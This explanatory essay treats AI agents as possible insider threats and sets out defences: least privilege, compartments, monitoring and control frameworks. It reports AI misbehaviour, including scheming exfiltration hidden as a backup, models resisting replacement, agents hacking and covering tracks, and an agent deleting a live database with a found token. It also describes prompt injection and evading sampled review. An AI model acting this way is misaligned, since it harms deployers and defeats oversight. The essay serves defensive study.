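# Treating one's own AI model as an insider threat, and what it costs

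## What it means to treat a model as a possible insider threat

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. Suppose an online retailer uses a coding agent. Its engineers have given the agent write access to the company's source code, an account on the internal chat system, and a credential (a secret string that works like a password) for the cloud servers that run the shop. When a customer reports that the checkout page rejects a valid card, the agent reads the code, finds the fault, edits two files, runs the tests and puts the corrected version live. The credential also gives the agent access to the database of customers' names, addresses and orders, because the engineers found it quicker to set up one broad permission than six narrow ones.

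An outside attacker who wanted that database would first have to steal a password or find a hole in the software. The agent already has access, and the server logs record whatever it does as authorised activity. Security teams call people with this kind of access insiders, and for decades they have planned for the chance that an employee or contractor will misuse it. Since 2025, several AI companies have begun to plan for AI agents in the same way. The safeguards, familiar from banks and government offices, are narrow permissions, divided information, second signatures and monitoring. All of them reduce the amount of work that gets done, including by agents that would never have done any harm.

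### Access, trust and betrayal

Paul Martin, who once headed the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute have tried to extend the older idea to AI. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ...". An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, such as data, infrastructure or its reputation. The insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access, or intending to exploit it, in ways that could cause harm. Martin and Mercer write that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". They had made the same argument in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a short commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

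Betrayal is an odd word for software. Martin and Mercer hold that language models lack consciousness in the human sense, so a misleading answer is no sign of deceitful intent. Yet in the RUSI commentary they accept findings that some models can already act deceptively in pursuit of illegitimate goals. This tension matters little because they define trust by the attitude of the trusting party, as an intention to accept vulnerability based on good expectations about someone else's behaviour. The retailer has accepted that vulnerability, and it loses its customer data whether or not the agent has anything that could be called intent.

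Their definition covers only those who have turned against the organisation or intend to. Planners need a wider one, because nobody can tell in advance which insiders are trustworthy. In the wider sense, an insider is any person or system with legitimate access to things an organisation values. An insider threat is the danger that an insider uses that access to cause harm, whether deliberately, by mistake or under an outsider's influence.

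Martin and Mercer give four reasons why insiders can do more damage than outsiders: the organisation trusts them, they have legitimate access, they understand the organisation and its security, and they may have authority over other people. The coding agent has trust and access by design. It learns much about the organisation and its security as it works, because the source code it reads includes the rules that decide when an alarm goes off. It has no formal authority, but if it asks an engineer for a wider permission in a chat message, the engineer may well grant it. The paper is useful for its concepts but offers little evidence that AI insiders exist. Its cases are mostly laboratory experiments, plus a robot that led twelve others away from their stations, and Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk flimsy for both people and AI.

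### Three causes of harm

Martin and Mercer sort insiders by characteristics that include how deliberate the harmful act is and how far an outsider directs it. Those two characteristics yield three causes of harm, and the retailer could lose its customer database through any of them.

Hostile intent means that the model deliberately acts against its deployer, the organisation that uses the model and is responsible for what it can access. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer or deployer did not intend. Researchers call it scheming when the model deliberately hides its misalignment while pursuing those aims. For example, the retailer's agent might copy the database to a server outside the company and describe the transfer in its work log as a routine backup.

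An agent can also cause damage by mistake, without any such aims. For example, if an engineer asks it to clear out old test records and it finds two databases with nearly identical names, it might empty the live one.

Compromise occurs when an outsider takes over or manipulates a model that was otherwise behaving as intended. For example, a stranger could file a bug report containing instructions for the agent to paste the cloud credential into a public comment. It makes sense to keep compromise separate from *intentional* harm by an AI because the intent is the outsider's and the remedy is different, although Martin and Mercer's RUSI commentary gives subversion by a foreign state or by criminals as an example of intentional harm.

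Clearer instructions and better database names would prevent some mistakes, and filters on incoming text would stop some compromises, but neither does much about hostile intent. A hostile agent can also exploit gaps in safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that staff read one in ten of the agent's changes. They will see about a tenth of a careless agent's bad changes, but a hostile agent that can work out which changes they will read can put all its bad ones among the rest. Planning for hostile intent is therefore more demanding than planning for error. Many safeguards against hostile intent also help with mistakes and compromises. For example, a credential that does not open the customer database protects the database in all three cases. But a monitor designed to detect concealment may miss an honest mistake.

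### A premise for design

The insider assumption is the design premise that a deployed model might deliberately work against its deployer, whether or not anyone believes that it does. A bank can require two people to open the vault without accusing its manager of anything, and the retailer can adopt this premise without any view on whether its agent has hostile aims. The retailer considers what would happen if the agent had such aims, and changes the system until that outcome would be tolerable. AI control is research into safeguards that hold even if the model deliberately works against them.

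The obvious alternative is to rely on the model's training. Developers train their models to follow instructions and avoid harm, and a deployer may reasonably expect that this has mostly worked. A deployer that did not build the model has only the maker's assurances, some test results, and perhaps a model card, which describes the model's purpose and performance. Martin and Mercer liken model cards to CVs. These documents describe the model as it was when tested, and Martin and Mercer point out that an AI system can turn harmful after deployment, when new data changes its behaviour, when well-meaning developers gradually rewrite its prompts, or when an outsider interferes. They also complain that technology companies pay for much of the research on AI safety and security, and compare this to tobacco companies' sponsorship of research on smoking.

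Training still matters under the insider assumption, since a well-trained agent should cause less trouble whatever safeguards are in place. But the assumption rules out giving a model unrestricted access just because it is probably well trained.

### How the idea reached companies

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*. Its researchers placed large language models (LLMs) from several developers in simulated companies, where some of the models harmed their fictional employer to protect a goal or avoid replacement. Anthropic advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight, and asked for more research and testing.

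A year later Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that it was applying the idea to agents inside Google. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Their main defence is still alignment, meaning training that makes a model safe and helpful. The additional layer is for "providing assurance even if alignment is imperfect". They compare it to the second set of pedals used by a driving instructor, who trusts the student but stays ready to brake. An agent gets wider permissions as its behaviour is verified.

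Google has more trusted AI models supervise its working agents. These supervisors review an agent's reasoning, plans and actions, and can block a step before it does damage. Google tracks the share of agent activity that it monitors, the share of misbehaviour that it catches, and the time it takes to respond. Safeguards tighten as a model becomes more able to evade detection or to do harm. Shah and Flynn accept a review of the transcript afterwards for low-risk, reversible actions, but want the system to block something like a major cyberattack before it happens.

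The assumption holds "for security-planning purposes", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*. Google DeepMind told Axios that truly dangerous autonomous agents are not here yet, and most of the incidents it had flagged in its own coding agents came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. So a company can treat its model as a possible insider threat while reporting little sign of hostile intent. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that AI models can reliably supervise other models. She told Axios that if a monitoring model protects its peer and does not flag failures, "the entire oversight architecture breaks".

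Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for the behaviour of models the company builds itself, whereas Google DeepMind's plan concerns the systems around the model. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main demands. Models must not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people. They must keep their reasoning visible, stay within the task an operator has set, and ignore instructions in web pages or other outside content to change the core rules. Any agent a model hands work to must accept limits at least as strict. Some prohibitions, such as the one on assisting cyberattacks, apply whatever a user or operator wants. A model must also count any breach of the code as a failure. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg, 2026) connects this rule with the worry that AI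 will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

The general reason Microsoft gives in its draft code of conduct is that containing, controlling and aligning superintelligent AI is "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026). A more immediate reason for Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was a hack in July that he called "a warning shot". About 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. The draft appeared while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version in developing models from 2027.

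A code like this still relies on training. If the training fails, the model may break the rule about shutdown along with the others. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), published less than four weeks after the draft, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for putting the controls elsewhere. He notes that engineers could trace what a traditional program did to a particular piece of code, but nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, the numbers that training sets. Companies nonetheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. Nadella argues that a maker's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility for what the model does on its behalf.

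Nadella therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. He cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. The essay sets out seven principles.

- Model diversity: no important outcome depends on one model alone, and no model verifies its own work.
- Observe everything: every meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record that people can read, so that staff can reconstruct an outcome without taking the model's word for it.
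- Verifiability: the organisation keeps testing the whole system, with failures, attacks and odd cases as well as successful tasks.
- Independent controls: the organisation can decide for itself what a model may access and do.
- Independent auditability: validation does not depend on the model under review, and no single model controls both a system's behaviour and the evidence about it.
- Containment: the organisation assumes a compromised model from the start, and an authorised person can always pause or shut it down in the middle of a task.
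- Incident disclosure: after a failure the organisation promptly tells those affected, and shares with the industry what went wrong and which controls failed.

Nadella recommends using models to watch other models but, like Song, is wary of the practice, warning that it can end in "nested black boxes", where one opaque system checks another. While Shah and Flynn, in Google DeepMind's announcement, plan for a model whose aims may be wrong, Nadella sets alignment aside and treats models as insider risks because they can make mistakes or be compromised, "not because they are necessarily malicious". Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, stresses that the remedy is ordinary, since companies already establish the identity of powerful insiders, limit their privileges and log their activity. Microsoft sells products for doing this, so the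 advice is also good for its business. But the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) places the advice in the context of a series of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, including a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted in a police homicide case.

### Likelihood and reach

Martin and Mercer define security risk as the amount of harm that is likely to arise if nobody takes further action. That amount depends on two quantities: how likely harm is, and how much harm the agent's access allows. For each cause, multiply the probability *p* by the size of the loss *H*, then add up the results:

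expected loss = *p*(mistake) × *H*(mistake) + *p*(compromise) × *H*(compromise) + *p*(hostile intent) × *H*(hostile intent)

The table applies this to the retailer's agent over one month, first with the broad credential and then with a narrow one that cannot open the customer database. All the figures are invented.

| Cause | Chance in a month | Loss, broad credential | Expected loss | Loss, narrow credential | Expected loss |
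|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 1 in 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Compromise | 1 in 200 | $2,000,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500 |
| Hostile intent | 1 in 2,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $50 |
| Total | | | $13,000 | | $2,550 |

For mistakes, the table uses a typical loss, because accidents vary in size and most are small. For compromise and hostile intent, it uses the worst loss the credential permits, assuming that an attacker or a hostile model would try to cause it. In this example, the narrow credential therefore greatly reduces the loss from compromise and hostile intent but doesn't reduce the loss from a typical mistake.

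The 1 in 2,000 chance of hostile intent is the least certain figure in the table. If the true chance is a hundred times higher, or 1 in 20, the expected monthly loss rises from $13,000 to $112,000 with the broad credential and from $2,550 to $7,500 with the narrow one. The retailer has no good way to measure this probability, which depends mostly on how someone else trained the model. It can, however, look up what the credential gives access to and issue a narrower one, though it then loses whatever work the agent needed the broader access to do.

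## Least privilege: limiting what an agent may do

The narrower credential follows the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege, or permission, is the right to do one kind of thing to one object, such as reading a particular file or restarting a particular server. The principle appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by the MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of how a computer with many users can keep each of them out of the others' data.

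Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that programs with few permissions have fewer ways to interfere with one another, and that after a misuse there are fewer programs to investigate. They gave the military rule of need-to-know as an example. These benefits don't depend on why a program misbehaves, so the principle carries over easily to an agent that might be careless, compromised or hostile.

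A working version of least privilege also draws on three of their other principles. Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses any access not expressly allowed. Complete mediation means that it checks every access, even repeated ones by the same program. Psychological acceptability means that protection is easy enough for people to apply correctly out of habit. Much of the trouble with least privilege starts when protection is harder to use than that.

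### One task, from request to expiry

Suppose the retailer rebuilds its system on these lines, and a customer again reports that the checkout page rejects a valid card.

The agent first needs its own identity. If it works through an engineer's account, the servers cannot distinguish between them, and the agent inherits every permission the engineer has accumulated. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of corporate security, describes the alternative, a service account that is used for exactly one business task, has only the permissions that task requires and is not tied to a human identity. Its examples include an agent that sorts support tickets and one that reviews code. A separate account also lets the retailer shut the agent out without locking out an engineer.

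Next, someone has to translate "fix the card error" into permissions. For this task the list might look as follows.

| Resource | What the agent may do | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read the checkout code and edit a separate copy of it | All other code |
| Test system | Run tests with fictional customers and cards | Real customer records |
| Error logs | Read the checkout page's errors from the past week | Logs of other services |
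| Release system | Submit one new version of the checkout page | Server settings, other releases, deletion of anything |

A developer can list the permissions an ordinary program needs once. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare its permissions when a user installs it, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed purpose until somebody types a request. In their example, a user tells an agent that operates a web browser to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The issue is a page on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and blocks everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session.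 If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, so the policy should change.

An agent that handles hundreds of requests a day would need hundreds of these lists. The retailer could prepare a template for each common kind of task, or have a second model predict the permissions from the request. Christodorescu and colleagues treat secure prediction as an open research problem, partly because an agent works with text from strangers. If the second model reads the customer's bug report, a dishonest customer can falsely claim in it that the repair requires access to the full order database.

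The permissions come with a time limit. The retailer might issue a credential that expires after two hours, or sooner if the agent finishes. Anthropic similarly requires privileged cloud identities used by its own staff and systems to re-authenticate every hour, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog ai.rud.is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent does 30 one-hour tasks a month. A permanent credential works for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, while the task credentials work for 30 of them, or about 4 percent. This greatly limits a thief who finds an old credential in a log file. It limits a hostile agent much less, because the agent holds a valid credential whenever it is working. For such an agent, expiry mainly prevents it from combining its current permissions with those from earlier tasks.

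While the task runs, every action the agent requests goes through a gateway, a conventional program that the model cannot alter. The gateway holds the real credentials, compares each request with the list, and either carries it out or refuses. This puts the controls outside the model, as Nadella asks. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model makes a poor gatekeeper because the same prompt can produce different outputs, and nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a rule. Even if it refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the 1 percent it allows.

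Written instructions to the agent have the same weakness. In the spring of 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in the company's test environment. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reports that it found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the live database and its backups without asking the founder, Jer Crane, what to do. According to securityv0's *The Incident* (2026), the agent's instructions included rules against guessing and against irreversible version-control commands. The hosting company eventually restored the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. A token without permission to delete would have protected the database however the agent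 interpreted its instructions.

The gateway also needs requests in a form that shows what they would do. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen is useless because the same point may be "save" on one page and "delete" on the next. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a deletion is recognisable. In another approach, which they illustrate with a system called CaMeL, the agent first writes a short program to complete the task, so that conventional tools can analyse the plan before anything runs.

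Once the new checkout page is live, the gateway cancels the credential and refuses the agent's next request.

Even perfectly applied least privilege would leave some harm possible. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on commercial agents and marked the security principles that each had violated. At least four violated least privilege, including one that leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin. A larger number involved information flowing where it should not, which can happen through permissions the agent needs. The retailer's agent must be able to change the checkout code to repair it, and with the same permission it could add code that copies card numbers.

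### When nobody can write the list

The card error is a convenient example because everybody knows roughly where the fault is. If an engineer instead asks the agent to find out why the shop has been slow since Tuesday, the cause could be in the code, the database, a server setting or a supplier's service, and the agent can only find out which by looking. Anyone who writes the permission list beforehand has to guess which of these the agent will need to access.

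If the guess is too narrow, the agent is refused legitimate actions, and these false denials add up quickly over a long task. Suppose a task needs *n* different permissions and the list includes each with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that the agent finishes without a false denial is *qⁿ*. With 20 permissions, that is about 67 percent if *q* = 0.98 and about 36 percent if *q* = 0.95. These figures are invented too, and real omissions tend to cluster, which would make the drop less steep. A list that looks nearly complete can therefore still interrupt most long tasks. The easy remedy is to add permissions until the interruptions stop, but that leads back toward the broad credential.

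In the GitLab example, an agent summarising issue 745 may discover that it depends on another issue and decide to summarise both, which most users would welcome. A policy that covers only issue 745 blocks this, but a policy loose enough to allow it may also let the agent follow a stranger's comment to an unrelated page. In both cases, text that the agent found while working has changed its task. Christodorescu and colleagues say that the cases differ in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and that present systems have trouble establishing where text came from.

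One compromise is to start the agent with read-only permission and make it ask for anything more. This suits investigations, which are mostly reading. Anthropic's engineers note that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to its live systems. But somebody must answer each further request, and people who get many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. The retailer could also erase the agent's working memory whenever its permissions change, so that nothing a stranger wrote earlier can influence the next stage. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure but a serious hindrance, because the agent forgets what it has just found out.

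An agent may also keep trying after it is refused access. At PocketOS, the agent tried a credential that did not work, then found one that did. Narrow permissions therefore protect little if the agent can read files containing credentials with broader permissions.

### Permissions that pile up

Even a good list of permissions tends to grow, because most organisations find it much easier to grant access than to take it back. An engineer waiting for a repair can add a permission in a minute and benefit immediately. Removing it later brings no visible benefit, and whoever removes it may be blamed if something breaks.

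Suppose the retailer's agent gains one permission a week and loses none. After a year it has 52, though a typical task needs six. Serious harm often requires two permissions together, for example one to read customer records and another to send data outside the company. Six permissions can form 15 such pairs, and 52 can form 1,326. Most pairs are harmless, but nobody is going to examine them all. (The figures are invented, but the number of pairs always grows roughly with the square of the number of permissions.)

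Expiry dates help because permissions then lapse unless somebody renews them, instead of lasting until somebody removes them. But they don't stop people from deliberately widening access, which happens quickly when agents are useful. Anthropic reports that access sufficient to take down an internal service became routine for its agents within twelve months.

Exemptions from safeguards can outlive their purpose in the same way. From May 2025 until April 2026, people recruited by outside vendors to give feedback on Anthropic's models could use them without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. According to ai.rud.is, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the company's disclosures, that the cause was a flag marking their traffic as internal use. The flag also disabled the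 log in which the filters record suspicious requests, so the usual warning that something was wrong never appeared. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. This exemption applied to people using a model, not to an agent's own permissions, but it shows how long an exception can last at a company that takes safeguards seriously.

### Overrides that become routine

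Access limits are sometimes too dangerous to enforce. A doctor may urgently need an unconscious patient's records without having permission to see them, so many hospital systems let staff override a refusal if they give a reason. Security engineers call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. The system records each override, and the prospect of later review is supposed to deter misuse.

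In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg analysed the access logs of an electronic patient record system in Norwegian hospitals to see how staff overrode their regular permissions and what reasons they recorded. The overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The logs were also too large for anyone to check for misuse, and many of the reasons were preset options or uninformative. When staff did give a real reason, it was often a need that the regular permissions could have met. Røstad and Edsberg therefore thought that hospitals could use more detailed logs to correct the regular permissions and reduce the need for overrides.

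Reviewing overrides can take more time than people expect. To use invented figures again, if a hospital group had 10,000 overrides a month and each took three minutes to check, review would take 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. An agent could produce that many overrides in far less than a month. It would also give a fluent and plausible reason for each one, so reviewers could no longer use vague reasons to identify overrides that needed a closer look.

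The hospital study covered one record system two decades ago, used by staff whose patients could suffer from a delay. A retailer's agent can usually wait, so it doesn't need the ability to override its own limits. Pressure to loosen those limits is more likely to come from employees. An engineer whose agent stops every few minutes has a strong reason to switch the checks off, and coding tools offer a setting for that.

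### Rules for outsiders, judgment for insiders

These difficulties raise the question of whether fixed permissions can contain a useful agent at all. Buck Shlegeris (2025) approaches it in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* by distinguishing two kinds of security. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control.

Companies protect themselves against outsiders mostly with fixed, automated rules. Nothing a user types into a Facebook post should give them access to another user's private messages, and no program a customer runs on Amazon's cloud service should reach another customer's files. The rules have to work without human help because there are so many users, and they can do so because each user needs only a few well-defined kinds of access.

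The same companies' engineers need to do a much wider range of things, and nobody can specify all of them in advance. They could abuse administrator rights or hide something harmful in the code they write. Usually, a colleague reviews new code and a second person approves sensitive commands, and both protections depend on human judgment. Shlegeris describes the two kinds of security as ends of a spectrum. Security staff investigate odd behaviour by outsiders, and companies also build tools that let engineers do most of their work through a fixed set of safe actions.

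In Shlegeris's experience, security staff at AI companies often picture the AIs that will do their engineering as outsiders working through a small, locked-down set of tools. Shlegeris guesses that AIs will instead need "the kind of wide-ranging access that insiders have", which fixed rules cannot protect, but adds that this may be wrong and that it is important to find out. If the guess is right, AI agents are hard to secure in two ways at once, because they need broad access, as employees do, and may greatly outnumber the people watching them, as users do. Deterrence is also weaker against AI agents. A company can dismiss or prosecute an employee who tests its defences, so a human insider gets few chances to learn from failed attempts.

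Several people who replied to Shlegeris's post developed the argument or disputed it. One supporter argued that humans would delay any task for which an agent lacks "employee-level privileges". A company could split the work between agents, so that one writes code in a test environment, another reviews it and a third guards sensitive data. But the supporter expected a single agent that handles everything to work better and cost less, and doubted that companies would resist using one.

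Another reader answered that the same temptation exists with people. A team of programmers would also deliver faster if everyone on it had full control of the live servers and the database, but most software companies do not allow it. Companies may have even more reason to divide roles among agents. If one programmer in a hundred keeps releasing dangerous code, the company can dismiss that person, losing about 1 percent of its staff. If one of a hundred identical agents does so, any correction has to apply to all hundred.

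A third reply argued that narrow roles suit software better than people, and that giving agents broad access is a habit carried over from managing people. Organisations give employees varied work and broad access partly because people get bored, need to see the larger purpose and take a long time to learn a new job. Someone who had to repeat one step a thousand times, requesting permission each time, would resign. An agent can read the documentation quickly, pass its results to another agent and request access to particular rows of a database with little delay.

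Another reader guessed that a company could get at least 80 percent of the benefit from 20 percent of the access, and wanted the agent to say when more access would help. Those numbers aren't based on any measurement. Even if they are right, the remaining benefit may include the work that companies most want from agents, such as tracing a fault across many systems or running a whole experiment. The reply about narrow roles also works only if somebody can divide the work in advance. That is realistic for sorting support tickets, but much less so for research, where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

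The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. For routine work, the retailer can treat its agent much like an outsider, with fixed rules and without human review. For open-ended work, it can still block many actions that no plausible version of the task requires. Shlegeris's argument applies to the remaining actions, which might be necessary for the task or might be sabotage, because a permission list cannot separate the two cases.

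### An open-ended task on a sensitive cluster

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses such a case. The accounts by ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz agree on the main events. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a large cluster of linked computers that held very sensitive resources. The task involved starting sub-agents, and old instructions that were still in force led the main agent to start them with the "dangerously skip permissions" setting, which lets an agent act without the usual permission checks. One sub-agent then deleted many jobs, the computations that people and programs had submitted to the cluster.

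The sub-agents had no permission checks, Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover them, and the company did not log this employee's use of AI. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion and shut them down.

Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible, since agents that start many jobs routinely delete them afterwards. But the company acknowledges that it cannot confirm this, because there is no monitoring record. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the model's intentions but much better evidence about the surrounding system. The missing jobs also made the harm conspicuous, whereas a sub-agent that quietly copied something from the cluster would not have left that sign.

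Nobody had decided that this task required permission to skip checks. The permission came from an instruction written for earlier work, and ai.rud.is attributes the lapse to nobody having revised it. Permissions usually accumulate this way. The main agent then passed the exemption on to every agent it started. A common rule against this is that no agent may give another more access than its current task allows. Microsoft's draft code similarly requires that any agent taking over work have limits at least as strict as those on the agent handing it over.

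The case also suggests that fixed rules can be useful even when a task is open-ended. Nobody could have listed everything the agent would need. But if the cluster's software records who started each job, a rule that an agent may delete only its own jobs would have prevented this loss, whether the cause was a mistake or malice. If Anthropic is right about what the agent was trying to do, the rule would not have hindered its task. However, a list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers its writer foresaw, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to refuse everything not expressly allowed.

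Anthropic has since introduced controls that it believes would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from bypassing the permission checks. At the time of the report, its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters. At the end of August, after a separate series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of its most capable agents. The company was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

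## Compartmentalization: limiting what an agent may know and reach

Compartmentalization means dividing information and systems so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. For example, Anthropic's agents ran a task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Running it on a separate cluster would have kept them away from those resources, while a rule against deleting other people's jobs would have left them on the same cluster.

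Governments have long compartmentalized secrets. Under the need-to-know rule, even an official with a high security clearance may read a file only if their work requires it. Saltzer and Schroeder counted need-to-know as an example of least privilege. The two overlap because reading a file is also a permission, but least privilege mainly limits what an agent can do, while need-to-know limits what it can learn or reach. An agent with read-only access to every file at the retailer cannot change anything, but it can learn every customer's address and the rules for when an alarm goes off. An agent that may edit and delete anything inside a sealed copy of the shop has broad permissions but can reach almost nothing outside that copy.

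Limits on knowledge matter most if the agent is hostile, because a hostile agent that has read the alarm rules can plan around them. A careless agent is no more dangerous for having read them. Knowledge is also hard to take back. The retailer can cancel a credential in a second, but it cannot recover a secret an agent has already copied into a message.

### Environments, memory and credentials

The most familiar compartment for an agent is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with few or no outside connections. The retailer could start a fresh one for each coding task, containing a copy of the checkout code and some fictional customers. The agent still needs to connect to the servers that run the model, which requires a key. Anthropic now asks outside companies that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to keep this key out of the sandbox.

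Memory also needs to be divided, because many agents keep notes between sessions. If one set of notes serves every project, a supplier's confidential price can turn up in an email to its competitor, and instructions that a stranger planted in one project can influence work on another. Separate notes for each project prevent both problems, but the agent then has to relearn some things in each project, such as that the test server fails under heavy load.

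The retailer may also run fifty copies, or instances, of the same model at once. Sharing one credential among them causes the same problem as letting an agent use an engineer's account, and anyone who steals it can access everything that any of the fifty needed. Giving each instance its own credential solves this, provided that the instances are also kept separate in other ways. For example, two agents with separate credentials and sandboxes can still pass a secret through shared notes.

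### Permissions that combine across agents

Suppose the retailer has one agent that answers customers and another that writes product news. The first can read customer records but can send messages only to the customer concerned. The second can publish on the shop's public website but cannot open customer records. Neither list of permissions would alarm someone who checked it. An engineer then lets the agents exchange messages so the news agent can learn which products customers ask about. Customer records can now reach the public website, although neither agent has gained access to any new file or system.

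*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such routes, and also misses an agent that cannot open a database itself but can approve another agent's request to open it. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others. Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way even when one agent only gives orders, because the reply may contain instructions planted by a stranger.

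Forty agents already form 780 possible pairs, so Parisel scores the meetings by how far apart the agents' permissions lie in the organisation. The company's systems form a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and teams at depth 2. For two actions on different resources, *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. If the customer records and the website belong to different departments, the smallest unit containing both is the whole company, so *D* = 0. With *F* = 1.75, the distance is 0.875. If they belonged to the same department, it would be about 0.22. Each extra level divides the distance by four and *F* can at most double it, so sensitivity never outweighs a whole level of the tree.

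The company chooses a threshold, and the map shows a link between two agents whenever they meet and the largest relevant distance between their actions reaches that threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following links.

Parisel presents a theory and an illustrative example, but no field data. A link on the map means only that influence is possible. A low score doesn't prove safety, because the score measures distance within the organisation, and two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero even if one of them is deletion. Before connecting two agents, the retailer can apply a cruder check that captures much of the idea by considering whether it would give both sets of permissions to one agent.

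### The price of twenty compartments

A hypothetical company uses agents on twenty projects, each with $1 million at stake. If all the agents share one identity, anyone who takes it over can reach every project, exposing $20 million. With a separate identity for each project, one takeover exposes at most $1 million.

The agents complete 1,000 tasks a week, and 15 percent of these need something from another project. If a person needs half an hour to read each request and release the right file, this takes 150 × 0.5 = 75 hours of staff time a week, or about two full-time employees.

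Suppose also that an hour costs $100 and that, each year, each project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outsider taking over the agent working on it.

| | One shared identity | Twenty separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers expected per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Largest loss from one takeover | $20 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss per year | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of crossings per year | $0 | $390,000 |
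| Total | $400,000 | $410,000 |

On these figures, the two arrangements cost nearly the same. Separate identities become clearly worthwhile if takeovers are more likely than 1 in 1,000, or if the company spends less on crossings, for example by redrawing the boundaries between projects. If 60 of the 150 weekly crossings are between the same two projects, merging them saves 30 hours a week but raises the largest loss from one takeover to $2 million.

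The calculation assumes that takeovers are independent, which is reasonable when an outsider compromises an instance but much less so when the model itself is hostile. If the same model works on all twenty projects and its training has given it harmful aims, all twenty instances may have those aims, and the exposure is $20 million again. Compartments still help a little, because each instance has to act with what it can find in its own project and the company has twenty chances to notice something wrong.

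The 75 hours also cover only crossings that somebody requests, and an agent, like a person, will not request information it does not know exists.

### Information withheld between agencies

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report concluded that the biggest impediment to combining intelligence from all sources was resistance to sharing it. Agencies required people to demonstrate a need to know before they could receive information. The Commission objected that this rule depends on someone being able to tell in advance who will need the information. The rule also depends on the risk of disclosure outweighing the benefit of wider sharing, which the Commission considered a Cold War assumption that no longer held.

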